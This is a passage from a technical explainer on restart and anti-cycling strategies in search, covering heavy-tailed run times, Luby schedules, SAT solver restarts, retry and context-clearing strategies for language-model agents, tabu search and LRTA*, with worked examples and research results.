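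A simple calculation shows how such traps produce a power law. Suppose a trap with d levels takes 2^d steps to search, and the probability that a run falls into a trap at least d levels deep is 0.7^d. The probability of needing at least x = 2^d steps is then 0.7^d, or about x^(−0.51). Each extra level doubles the number of steps but reduces the probability by only 30%, so the average number of steps is infinite.

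A restart gives the search another chance to make good early choices. Without restarts, about 70% of searches on a larger and emptier grid failed to find a solution within 300 backtracks. Restarting after every 4 backtracks reduced this to about 0.01%. The table shows how the cutoff, the number of backtracks allowed before a restart, affected searches on a planning problem in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Results are in backtracks, averaged over 100 searches.

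| Cutoff | Runs that succeed before the cutoff | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best cutoff, the program abandons 99% of runs. Raising the cutoff from 32 to 250 makes each failed run almost eight times as long but adds only 0.4 percentage points to the success rate. The ordinary program, which makes no random choices, took 108 minutes to solve this problem. With random choices and restarts, it took 95 seconds on average. On a block-stacking problem, where the researchers saw no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

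Not all hard problems produce heavy tails. Gomes and colleagues found none on unsolvable problems, where every run has to search the whole tree. They also found none when they ran WalkSAT, the local search described earlier, on the same package-delivery problem.

The gain from restarts can be modest for local search. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (Lorenz and Nickerl, 2019) measured this gain by running ProbSAT, a local search program, 300 times on each of 1,632 solvable random problems. Choosing the best cutoff for restarting on each problem in hindsight made the program 1.39 times as fast on average. When a trained model predicted the cutoff from the problem itself, the average gain fell to a factor of 1.06.

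Heavy tails also occur when a trained neural network guides the search. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2022) studies Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. The program keeps a list of positions it has reached and explores the most promising one next, based partly on the network's estimate of how likely the latest move is to be right. The researchers switched off random parts of the network to make runs differ. On some puzzles, most runs were short and a few were extremely long. On very hard puzzles, most runs didn't finish in a reasonable time, but a few were short. Restarts helped in both situations.

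### Choosing a cutoff with and without the distribution

In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that if the distribution of T is known, no schedule of restarts beats using the same well-chosen cutoff every time. Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) explain why in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*. A failed run reveals nothing new about the distribution, and the next run has the same odds, so the cutoff that was best for the first run is also best for the second. The best cutoff is the value that minimises M in the formula above, and it may be infinite, meaning no restarts.

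The distribution is rarely known in practice. For this case, Luby and colleagues proposed a schedule of run lengths that works reasonably well for any distribution:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds the next power of two, so the same seven numbers come next, followed by an 8. A user can multiply all the lengths by a constant, so that a 1 stands for, say, 100 steps.

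The sequence spreads its time equally over different run lengths. Its first 15 entries contain eight 1s, four 2s, two 4s and one 8, so each length gets 8 steps in total. One of these lengths will be close to the best cutoff. The search wastes the time it spends on the others, but the number of lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time. If the best fixed cutoff gives an average total time of L, this schedule's average is at most a constant times L log L. Luby and colleagues also proved that no schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

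In the example where half of all runs take 10 steps and half take 1,000, the schedule needs about 137 steps on average, compared with 505 without restarts and 20 with the best cutoff. It needs more than 20 because it spends many steps on runs of 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps, which are too short to succeed. If the schedule counts in units of 10 steps instead of single steps, the average falls to about 22. Even a rough estimate of how long a successful run takes can therefore remove most of the extra steps.

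Gomes and colleagues found that the schedule often took too long to reach useful run lengths, so they preferred to try several fixed cutoffs, starting low. Another common schedule multiplies the cutoff by a constant after every failure. It reaches long runs quickly. In *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques*, however, Haim and Walsh (2009) point out that it has no comparable guarantee. In the worst case, its average running time can exceed that of the best fixed cutoff by any factor.

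Amato and colleagues tested the Luby schedule and several new ones on programs that plan a robot's movements by random sampling. Restarts made these programs at least three times as fast in many cases, but gave no advantage on a task where the running time varied little.

All these results apply to restart schedules that ignore what happens during a run. A program that could distinguish promising runs from hopeless ones might do better than the best fixed cutoff.

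### Why solvers restart often but keep what they have learned

Most modern SAT solvers, the programs that solve satisfiability problems, combine backtracking with clause learning. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of its choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Suppose it has set A, B and C to true and finds that A and C can't both be true, whatever the value of B. It adds the clause "not A or not C". From then on, whenever it sets A to true, it also sets C to false. A single learned clause can rule out a large part of the search tree.

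When the solver restarts, it erases its current assignment but normally keeps the learned clauses. A restart therefore loses little work, because the solver doesn't have to rule out the same combinations again. *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (Zhang, Chen and Cai, 2024) reports that solvers may restart hundreds of times per second.

Learned clauses also let a solver restart often and still prove that no solution exists. Plain backtracking has to get through the whole tree between two restarts to prove this. A clause-learning solver can assemble the proof over many short runs, as *Towards Ultra Rapid Restarts* (Haim and Heule, 2014) explains.

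The solver carries information from one run to the next, so its runs are no longer independent and the formula for M doesn't apply. Haim and Walsh point out that the guarantee for the Luby sequence doesn't apply either, for the same reason, although several successful solvers have used that sequence.

*Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (Li, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers no longer accept heavy tails as the explanation for why restarts help clause-learning solvers. Another explanation is that restarts let the solver rebuild its assignment in a better order, which leads it to learn more useful clauses. In a method named after the solver Glucose, the solver restarts when its latest clauses look less useful than average. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) reports that most implementations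 have switched to this method.

Early mistakes can still trap a solver that learns clauses. Li and colleagues proved this for a family of solvable problems whose size depends on a number n. Their model solver sets each variable to a random value. It has to give the right values to a small group of key variables, and its chance of doing so is 1/n. A wrong value leaves a problem with no solution, and the solver can undo the mistake only after proving this, which takes exponentially many steps. Without restarts, the solver therefore almost always needs exponential time when n is large. With restarts, it can set the key variables first and start again if any value is wrong. The chance that n² such attempts all fail is

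(1 − 1/n)^(n²) ≤ e^(−n).

The proof assumes that the solver chooses the best variables to set and the best moments to restart, so it doesn't show how much a real solver gains.

How often to restart depends on whether a solution exists. In *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes*, Biere and Fröhlich ran one solver on 300 competition problems, restarting it after a fixed number of contradictions and varying that number between tests. When the solver restarted after every 8 contradictions, it found solutions to 49 problems and proved 90 unsolvable. When it restarted after every 256, it found solutions to many more problems, 83, and proved slightly fewer unsolvable, 85.

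Keeping information can also slow a solver down. Besides the clauses, solvers usually keep a ranking of the variables by importance and each variable's last value, so after a restart they tend to return to the region they just left. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a leading solver, Kissat-MAB, 100 random starting orders on each problem. On solvable problems, about a quarter of these runs were at least twice as fast as with the normal order, and another quarter took at least twice as long. Run lengths varied much less on unsolvable problems.

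They then made the solver discard part of its information at occasional restarts, typically about three times per problem. The table shows how many of 400 competition problems it solved.

| What Kissat-MAB forgets | Solutions found | Proved unsolvable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 121 | 272 |
| Order of the variables | 159 | 122 | 281 |
| Last values of the variables | 156 | 122 | 278 |
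| Learned clauses | 158 | 109 | 267 |

Forgetting the order helped most. Forgetting the clauses helped the solver find solutions but made it worse at proving that none exist, since such a proof is built from those clauses. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried ten frequencies of forgetting on these same problems and reported the best. Forgetting at every restart made performance much worse.

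A solver can safely keep a learned clause after a restart because the clause follows logically from the problem. The variable order is only a guess about where to search, and a wrong guess can lead repeated runs into the same region.

### What the theory assumes

The formula for M applies when runs are independent and each has the same chance of success. If every run fails for the same reason, such as missing information, more restarts won't help.

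Pooling data from many problems can hide whether restarts help. Suppose that run lengths are exponential with a mean of 10 steps on half of the problems and a mean of 1,000 on the other half. The pooled runs have a mean of 505 and a median of about 34, so comparing the median with the mean suggests that restarts would help. But restarts make no difference on any single problem. The long runs come from hard problems, and a restart returns to the same hard problem. For this reason, Gomes and colleagues ran their program thousands of times on single problems.

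Restarts must also be cheap. If each one costs s extra steps, the average total becomes

M = (E[min(T, c)] + P(T > c) × s) / P(T ≤ c).

In the example with runs of 10 and 1,000 steps, if each restart takes as long as s steps, a cutoff of 10 gives an average total of 20 + s steps, so restarting saves time as long as s is less than 485. Slower restarts favour higher cutoffs. In the package-delivery problem, the best cutoff, 16, needs about 110 restarts on average, but if each restart took as long as 1,000 backtracks, the best cutoff in the table would be 250.

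A third assumption is that the search can reliably check whether an answer is correct. A SAT solver can check a solution by going through the clauses, so it never stops at a wrong one. If the check is unreliable, each restart gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose 1% of runs produce a correct answer that passes the check, another 1% produce a wrong answer that passes, and the rest produce nothing that passes. A search that restarts until something passes will end with a wrong answer half of the time.

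Finally, each run must begin from the same starting state. A SAT solver can erase its assignment. The robot planners in the tests by Amato and colleagues can also restart freely, because they work out a path before the robot moves. If the robot had moved during a failed attempt, the next attempt would begin somewhere else, and the goal might be harder to reach from there. An agent that has changed files has the same problem.

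## Restarting a language-model agent

The restart formula applies if each new run on a problem is independent of earlier runs and has the same odds of success. Agents often don't meet these conditions. Their tasks vary widely in difficulty, so a failed run is a sign that the next run on that task will probably fail too. An agent that retries within a single run also still has the failed attempt in its context.

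### When the task decides how long a run takes

In the earlier example, half of all runs, at random, took 10 steps and the rest took 1,000, so restarting after 10 steps reduced the average from 505 steps to 20. Suppose instead that run length depends on the task, and the agent always needs 10 steps on half of its tasks and 1,000 on the other half. The pooled run lengths have the same distribution, but an agent restarted every 10 steps never solves the 1,000-step tasks.

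The agent still solves one task per 20 steps on average if it moves to a new task after each cutoff, for as long as new tasks last. If it finishes every task it starts, it solves one per 505 steps. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called Reset-and-Discard, which counts whole attempts instead of steps. The agent makes one attempt at each task in a queue, drops the tasks it solves, and puts the others at the back for another round.

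The method works because repeated failure is evidence that a task is hard. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the other half, and nobody knows which are which. The first attempt at a task succeeds 25.5% of the time. If it fails, the task is more likely to be hard, and the next attempt has only a 17.4% chance of success. After three failures the chance is 6.6%, and after five it is 2.6%.

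In general, let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given task, with p varying from task to task. Among tasks that have already failed n − 1 times, the average chance of success on the next attempt is

π_n = E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[(1 − p)^(n−1)].

The factor (1 − p)^(n−1) is the chance that a task is still unsolved after n − 1 attempts. It is largest for tasks with a small p, so hard tasks count for more in the average as n grows, and π_n falls. An attempt is therefore most likely to succeed on the task with the fewest failures so far. An agent that moves on after every failure always picks such a task, so it solves the most tasks on average for any number of attempts. In the example, it needs about 3.9 attempts per solved task while new tasks last, compared with 51 if it stays with each task until it succeeds.

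The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that only the number of failures is known. A harness that could detect that one task was nearly finished might do better by continuing it.

Meir and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from Python projects on GitHub. They used other researchers' published results from 250 independent runs per issue by an agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which solved an issue in 14.4% of attempts. They replayed these results for 266 issues in different orders. To solve 5% of the issues, the agent needed 95 attempts if it moved on after each failure and 3,340 if it stayed with each issue until it succeeded. To solve 25%, it needed 922 attempts if it moved on and 16,165 if it stayed. Across all targets, moving on took 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

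These savings are large partly because the alternative lets an agent fail hundreds of times at one issue before it tries the next, which few people would allow. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with different limits on the number of attempts per turn. With a total of two attempts per problem, the model solved 80.0% if it moved on after every failure and 73.1% if it moved on after two. With a total of five, the figures were 88.2% and 87.3%. Any small limit brings most of the benefit once the budget is moderately large.

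In the SWE-bench Lite data, the share of issues still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−0.12), so ten times as many attempts still leave about three-quarters of those issues unsolved. This heavy tail comes from differences between issues, so it doesn't mean that restarts would help on any single issue.

The method also depends on a reliable check, since the agent never returns to a task it has wrongly marked as solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B eventually solved 99.0% with a perfect check. With a simulated check that accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, it stopped at 90.3%.

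Reset-and-Discard allocates effort across many tasks, so it doesn't help a single stuck run. The user of the web-shop agent has one failing test and no other task to move to. Even with a long queue, the tasks left after several rounds are mostly hard, and Meir and colleagues suggest passing them to a larger model.

### Retries in the same context

In Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, the Context-Contaminated Restart Model describes an agent that retries with its failed attempt still in the context. A task takes T tool calls in a row, and a single error makes the attempt fail. In the first attempt, each call goes wrong with probability ε_0. In later attempts, the context contains earlier mistakes, and the probability rises to ε_1. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p_0 = (1 − ε_0)^T and each later one with the lower probability p_1 = (1 − ε_1)^T. The chance of success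 within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)^(K−1).

If the harness clears the context before every retry, each attempt has the same chance of success as the first, p_0, and the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p_0)^K. This is always higher than the chance without clearing, so Yang advises clearing the context. But the advice follows directly from assuming that a failed attempt in the context makes success less likely and that clean attempts are independent.

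Yang fits the model to results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked for solvability. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* states that the company's coding agent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% chance of success, would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model matches the reported 81.2% when p_1 = 0.113. If each attempt is assumed to take eight calls, the error rate per call rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% in the first attempt to 23.9% in later ones.

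This close fit is weak evidence for the model because it has two adjustable probabilities and only two numbers to match. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't say that the failed attempts stayed in the context.

Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same two numbers without any contamination. Suppose every attempt starts from a clean context, and the agent always solves 69.3% of the issues, has a 50% chance at each attempt on another 13.6%, and never solves the remaining 17.1%. It then solves 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

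Yang's own comparison data show the same pattern. An agent called USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, although each retry started fresh. If every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes this shortfall to task difficulty, which could also explain some or all of Verdent's.

### Whether a clean retry helps

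The advice to clear the context seems to conflict with Gumaan's experiment, described earlier. When Gumaan deleted each failed step from an agent's record, the agent, a small model using greedy decoding, repeated its failed actions far more often.

Much of the conflict comes from how the agents choose their tokens. Yang's formula for clean retries assumes that each retry is a new random draw. With greedy decoding and tools that always respond the same way, a clean retry exactly repeats the first attempt. Ten attempts then have the same chance of success as one, and a retry with the failure in its context is better because it can go differently. Gumaan notes that random sampling would make clean retries vary.

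Sampling makes a restarted agent less certain to repeat its mistake, but repeats are still common. If a model gives the wrong call a 90% probability at the decisive step and the right call 10%, a clean retry will usually repeat the mistake. In the earlier experiment that removed the record of a call, Qwen3-8B sampled its actions and still repeated the call about half the time.

An agent can repeat itself often and still succeed, so it also matters whether a study measures repeats or solved tasks. In the 90% example, ten clean retries have a 65% chance of including at least one right call. Gumaan's clearest result is about repeats, while Yang's model is about solved tasks. Gumaan's agent solved 10 of 24 tasks with the usual record and 8 with failed steps deleted, a difference that could be due to chance.

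Meir and colleagues ran a fairer test on GSM8K, sampling at a temperature of 0.8, giving both kinds of retry the same problems and counting how many were solved. In one version of Reset-and-Discard, each new attempt began from the original prompt. In the other, the prompt also included the previous answer and a note that it was wrong. After an average of two attempts per problem, Llama 3.1 8B left 1.8% of the problems unsolved with clean prompts and 5.8% with the failed answers included. The larger Llama 3.3 70B left 3.0% unsolved with clean prompts and 2.5% with the failed answers. The small model therefore solved fewer problems when it saw its failed answers, while the large one was little affected. The test covered single answers to maths problems, not long runs with tools.

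Programming experiments also favour fresh starts, at least for small models. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, let models write a program for each HumanEval problem and then repair it up to five times, using error messages. They describe the effectiveness of the t-th repair as

E(t) = E_0 e^(−λt),

where E_0 is the share of problems solved by the first program and λ is the rate of decay. For the 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, λ is 0.97, so effectiveness halves in about 0.7 attempts. Most of the 18 models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

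The model repairs easy errors first, so later repairs would succeed less often even with a clean context, just as π_n falls with n. The decay alone therefore doesn't prove that old attempts confuse the model.

Adnan and Kuhn therefore also tried clearing the conversation when the formula predicted a loss of 50% or 80%, while keeping the total at six attempts. They tested both points with nine models. Accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons and fell by one problem in each of the other two. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1%. The new programs must have differed from the old ones, since exact copies would have failed again.

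Most of these models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and HumanEval problems are short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all the problems within about two attempts, which left nothing for a fresh start to improve. The evidence that clean retries help is therefore strongest for small models that sample their answers, and it is weak evidence about today's most capable agents on long tasks.

### What to carry across a restart

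A harness can keep part of an agent's earlier work when it restarts the agent. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared a restart from nothing with one that kept the earlier code. A small monitor tracked agents working on SWE-bench Verified and stopped runs that it predicted would fail. The same model then started a new run with an empty context and the original files. In one version, it also had a tool for viewing, applying or removing the edits from the stopped run. These edits were not applied at the start, and the prompt described them as unverified.

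Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the issues without a monitor, 66.8% when restarted from scratch, and 71.8% when restarted with the old edits available.

The monitor's false alarms explain most of this pattern. At the setting used, it stopped about 39 of every 100 runs, of which roughly 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Restarts from scratch rescued 4.6 of the 23 but lost 4.4 of the 16, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. With the old edits available, restarts rescued 6.6 and lost only 1.4. The edits helped most when the stopped run would have succeeded.

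These figures also confirm how much task difficulty matters. Restarting from scratch succeeded in about 20% of the cases where the stopped run would have failed, and in about 73% of those where it would have succeeded. If every run were equally likely to succeed, both rates would be about 67%.

Compared with one uninterrupted run per issue, restarts from scratch used 18% more tokens, and restarts that kept the edits used 44% more. Part of the 44% came from waiting to stop a run until it had gone five steps without an edit, so that the saved code was not half-finished. When the harness saved the code immediately, it lost 18.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, compared with 8.8% when it waited. Because restarts that kept the edits used more tokens, some of their advantage may come from the extra work. The two other models tested gained less, 3.8 and 3.0 percentage points with the edits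 kept and 1.6 and 1.4 without.

Wang and colleagues chose code over a written summary because they noticed that long summaries tied the new run to the old one's faulty reasoning. Their main comparison doesn't include a restart with a summary, so it can't confirm this.

Written notes did help in a longer search. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026) describes Engram, a system that divides a research task among a series of agents. Each agent forms a hypothesis, writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results. When it decides to stop, it saves its code, logs and scores in an Archive. It also adds a short entry to a Research Digest, covering what it tried, what it learned, what didn't work and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context and reads from either store as needed.

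One test task was to write a program that plans the cheapest way to copy data from one cloud region to several others. Each method got ten runs of up to 100 evaluations, all using OpenAI's o3 model. The table shows the cost of the best plan from each run, averaged over the ten runs. The best human-designed method produced a plan costing $626.

| Arrangement | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent, full context | $903 |
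| One agent, older context compressed | $766 |
| Four independent agents, best result kept | $706 |
| Series of agents, best code passed on | $700 |
| Series of agents, Archive but no Digest | $682 |
| Series of agents, Digest but no Archive | $667 |
| Series of agents, Digest and Archive | $665 |

Most of the improvement came from starting with fresh contexts. Four agents that shared nothing did almost as well as a series that passed on its best code. Written findings added about $35 more, and most of that seems to have come from the Digest. The $2 difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much.

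Part of the single agent's deficit comes from running fewer useful experiments before its context filled up. The comparison also controls for the number of evaluations but not for the cost of the model. A run of Engram and a run of the four independent agents each cost about $30.

A Research Digest resembles the learned clauses that a SAT solver keeps across restarts. Unlike those clauses, which follow logically from the problem, an agent's lessons may be wrong. An agent that writes "this approach doesn't work" usually knows only that one version of it failed. If the right solution needs that approach and later agents believe the note, they won't find the solution however many times they restart.

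This nearly happened in one of Engram's runs. The best plan so far cost $772 when an agent tried treating the task as a mathematical optimisation problem, which produced a plan costing $1,104. The next agent failed to improve on that and reported that there were no opportunities for improvement. A third agent kept the approach but made the optimisation problem smaller, and reached $644. After the first two attempts, an agent could reasonably have written a note ruling out optimisation, which would have steered later agents away from the best solution.

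In Engram, later agents can use past failures as information, and they can check a claim in the Digest against the raw results in the Archive. In another run, two agents had marked a route-planning idea as ineffective, and a later agent tested it again before giving it up.

A list of failed approaches is therefore safest if it records what happened as well as the conclusion. For the web-shop agent, "changed the comparison in the postage file, and the test still failed with the same price" is more useful than "the fault is not in the postage file", because it describes a result that a new run can check, whereas the conclusion could be false if the edit contained a mistake. The next agent can also check saved code by running it, but the code may draw the agent back to a poor design.

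If the harness clears the conversation but leaves half-finished edits in the files, the new run starts with those edits and no explanation of them. Wang and colleagues avoided this by restoring the original files.

### One long run or several short ones

A harness can also divide a fixed budget among several runs from the start and keep the best result. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied when this helps. They gave four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 14 open-ended problems such as packing shapes or speeding up code for graphics processors. A program scored each solution, and each session had a budget of 100 million tokens.

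To combine scores from different problems, they used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts improve at a known rate on this scale. Take n attempts in one group and m in another, all drawn from the same distribution without ties. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the odds that it belongs to the first group are n to m. The first group's lead is therefore

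400 log₁₀(n/m)

points, whatever the distribution of scores. Ten times as many independent attempts always add 400 points.

An agent that gains more than this as its budget grows is making good use of its earlier work. Below this rate, the same tokens would do more in a new session. Several agents exceeded the rate at small budgets, but all four were below it by the largest budgets when the results from all problems were combined, though they were still improving. From the first few context compressions onwards, they improved no faster than independent attempts. This fits the earlier evidence that compression causes agents to lose information, but the timing alone doesn't prove that compression caused the slowdown.

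Liu and colleagues chose each session's length based on the point where an agent fell below the line. On a shape-packing problem, they therefore split 100 million tokens among three sessions. The best of the three beat one long session by 264 points and the best of ten short sessions by 355, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. As in classical search, restarting too early or too late can give worse results.

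*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a similar slowdown on a machine-learning task. An agent's average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. For the cost of one 12-hour run, a user could run two 6-hour agents and keep the better result. To match that, a single agent would have needed to gain about 3.4 points between hours 6 and 12.

Other experiments favour continuing the same work over restarting. *SPROUT* (2026) tested an agent on software issues that it had failed to solve at first. In each round, the agent received feedback on its failed attempts and could make several new ones in parallel. In a single round, increasing the number of parallel attempts from 4 to 32 raised the share of solved issues only from 75.2% to 77.9% and more than tripled token use. For the same maximum number of attempts, spreading them over more rounds solved more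 issues and used fewer tokens.

Similarly, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that on competitive programming problems, a model did better by checking and refining one solution than by writing several independently. At 160,000 tokens, it solved about 49% of the problems with refinement and 45% with parallel attempts. Combining the two worked best, with up to 16 parallel attempts and 16 rounds of refinement in each.

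Run length probably explains much of the disagreement. The programming experiment's budget per problem was hundreds of times smaller than the 100 million tokens in the sessions that slowed down. *SWE-Lego* (2026) found both patterns with one agent on software issues. When time was short, giving the agent more turns worked better than additional independent runs. Beyond a certain number of turns, the agent had usually either succeeded or met an obstacle that more turns couldn't overcome, and several independent runs did better. This comparison was at equal waiting time, which favours parallel runs because they can share hardware efficiently.

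Whether to restart also depends on feedback. Each round in *SPROUT* gave the agent new information about its mistakes, which independent attempts would have lacked. An agent that repeats a call and gets the same observation learns almost nothing, so it loses little by restarting. The classical comparison between the work left in the current run and the length of a new one still applies, but only for the particular task. The new run may also need different information or a different approach to have better odds.

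## Forbidding repeats: tabu search and its use in agents

A tabu list forbids recent moves, so a stuck run can continue without a restart but has to try something else. In classical search, the code that chooses moves also enforces the list. A language model can choose a forbidden move even when the list is in its context, so the harness may have to block that move.

### Crossing a barrier

Seven positions in a row have these costs, and lower is better:

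| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a search without memory always moves to the better of its neighbours, even if both are worse than its current position. Starting at position 1, it goes to 2 and then to 3. Both neighbours of 3 are worse, but 4 is better than 2, so it moves to 4. From 4, position 3 is better than position 5, so it moves back. It alternates between 3 and 4 forever and never reaches position 7.

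Now suppose the search may not return to the position it has just left. It moves from position 3 to position 4 as before. It can't go back to position 3, so it continues to position 5, although that raises the cost from 3 to 4. From there it goes to position 6 and then position 7.

*Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) describes the general procedure. At each step, the search takes the best allowed move from its current candidate, even if that move makes the score worse, and then updates its list of forbidden moves. It records the best candidate found so far separately, so that candidate isn't lost when the search moves to a worse one. The search stops after a set number of steps, either in total or since it last found a new best candidate.

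The ban contains no information about where the solution is. On a line, it only keeps the search moving in the same direction. If position 2 had an objective value of 2.5 instead of 4, a search starting at 3 would go left to 2 and then to 1, where its only move is forbidden. Glover's procedure then lifts the oldest ban whose removal lets the search move. The search turns round and reaches position 7 after eight moves in total instead of four.

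### How long a ban lasts and when the search may break it

The length of a ban is called its tenure. For problems such as satisfiability, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a tenure of t to mean that the search may not change any variable it changed in the last t steps.

A tenure of 1 stops the search from returning to the position it has just left, but it doesn't prevent longer cycles. If three positions form a triangle, the search can still go round them forever. When each position stays forbidden for t steps, the shortest cycle has t + 2 positions. A longer tenure makes cycles less likely, but it also leaves the search fewer moves to choose from. Glover reports that, in practice, a stable range of tenures prevented cycling and led to good solutions, though no theory explained why.

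A ban often blocks more than the return it is meant to prevent, because the list stores only part of each move. In the earlier satisfiability problem with four variables, suppose the search has flipped C, A and D, going from 0000 through 0010 and 1010 to 1011. With a tenure of 3, all three variables are still forbidden. The ban on C blocks the move to 1001, which the search has never visited. The only flip left, B, leads to the solution, 1111. But if the search were at 1101 with C still forbidden, the ban would block the only flip that reaches the solution.

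An aspiration rule lets the search break a ban when the result is good enough. A common version allows any move that beats the best score so far, so it would allow the flip from 1101 to 1111. Such a move must lead somewhere new, because no earlier solution scored as high.

Glover also describes a more permissive rule. For each score q, the search records the best score it has reached in one move from any candidate that scored q. It may make a forbidden move from a candidate with score q if the result would beat that record. Such a move can't repeat an earlier move from the same candidate, because the record would already include the earlier move's result.

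Tabu lists usually forbid reversing a move. Glover reports that lists which only forbid repeating a move typically work badly, because the search can immediately undo each step. The two rules are the same for a true-or-false variable, since a second flip undoes the first, but they differ for an agent's edits. If the web-shop agent changes "more than 50" to "50 or more" and then changes it back, the second edit does not repeat the first, so a ban on repeats would have no effect until the third edit.

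A good tenure is hard to choose in advance, so *The Reactive Tabu Search* (Battiti and Tecchiolli, 1994) describes a method that adjusts it during the run. The method checks each new candidate against those already visited and raises the tenure when it detects a cycle. In the triangle, raising the tenure from 1 to 2 would force the search out, provided there is another way to go. If too many candidates recur too often, the method makes a series of random moves, which is longer when recent cycles have been longer. Storage techniques such as hashing keep the time for each check roughly constant as the record grows.

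### Raising the estimated cost of visited states

A search can also avoid endless cycles without forbidding anything. Richard Korf's LRTA* (learning real-time A*), published in 1990, keeps an estimate h(x) of the remaining cost from each state x to the goal. If a move from x to a neighbour y costs c(x, y), the search calculates c(x, y) + h(y) for every neighbour and moves to the one with the lowest total. Before it leaves, it updates the estimate for x:

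h(x) ← max( h(x), min over y of [c(x, y) + h(y)] ).

A state that looked close to the goal but led nowhere therefore becomes less attractive with each visit.

Suppose the seven costs above are the starting estimates and every step costs 1. From position 3, the total is 1 + 4 = 5 through position 2 and 1 + 3 = 4 through position 4. The search moves to position 4 and raises the estimate for position 3 from 2 to 4. Both neighbours of position 4 now have a total of 5. If the search breaks the tie by going right, it reaches position 7 in four moves in total. If it goes left, the estimates keep rising until it comes back and crosses to position 7. With the least favourable choice at every tie, it arrives after ten moves.

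LRTA* always reaches a goal if there are finitely many states, the starting estimates are finite, every move has a positive cost, and a goal is reachable from every state. To see why, suppose the search went on forever without reaching a goal. From some point on, it would visit only a fixed set of states, each again and again. Each time it had revisited them all, the lowest estimate in the set would have risen by at least the smallest move cost, so the estimates in the set would grow without limit. Since a goal is reachable, at least one state in the set has a neighbour outside it, whose estimate would stay the same. Eventually that neighbour would have the lowest total and the search would move there, which contradicts the assumption that it stays in the set.

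Korf also proved that if the starting estimates never exceed the true distances to the goal, and the search keeps its estimates over repeated trips, it eventually learns a shortest route. The example doesn't meet the first condition, because the starting estimate for position 5 is 4 and the true distance is 2. Glover mentions a guarantee for tabu search too, but only in simple settings and with a tenure that keeps growing.

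For an agent, the condition most likely to fail is that the goal stays reachable. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file it needs may enter a state from which it can't complete the task, however much it learns. The agent must also recognise states it has visited before. If the state included a full, growing history, no state would ever repeat, so raised estimates would never affect a later choice.

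### Listing rejected options does not make a model avoid them

Many agent systems show the model what it has already tried so that it will choose something else. Chen, Chen and Vong tested whether this works in *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026). They asked three open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, to improve a second agent that operates phone apps from screenshots. At each of 30 steps, the model chose one of 40 named edits, such as a change to the agent's instructions. The program kept the edit if it raised the agent's accuracy on 60 test items by more than two percentage points. It then added the edit, the new accuracy and two examples of failures to the history shown to the model.

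Because every edit had a fixed name, the researchers could identify repeats exactly. They also stored each accuracy result, so retesting an edit on the same version of the agent could reveal nothing new. Even so, 28%, 32% and 63% of the three models' valid proposals repeated an edit that the run had already tested on the same version. The models could no longer see some of these earlier tests, because half of the runs showed them only the last eight entries.

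Seeing that an edit had been rejected often didn't stop the models from choosing it, either. When the history showed at least one rejected edit for the current version, the models chose one of those edits in 329 of 924 cases. In a separate test, where the researchers selected most of the rejected edits at random, the models chose a rejected edit in only 5 of 180 cases.

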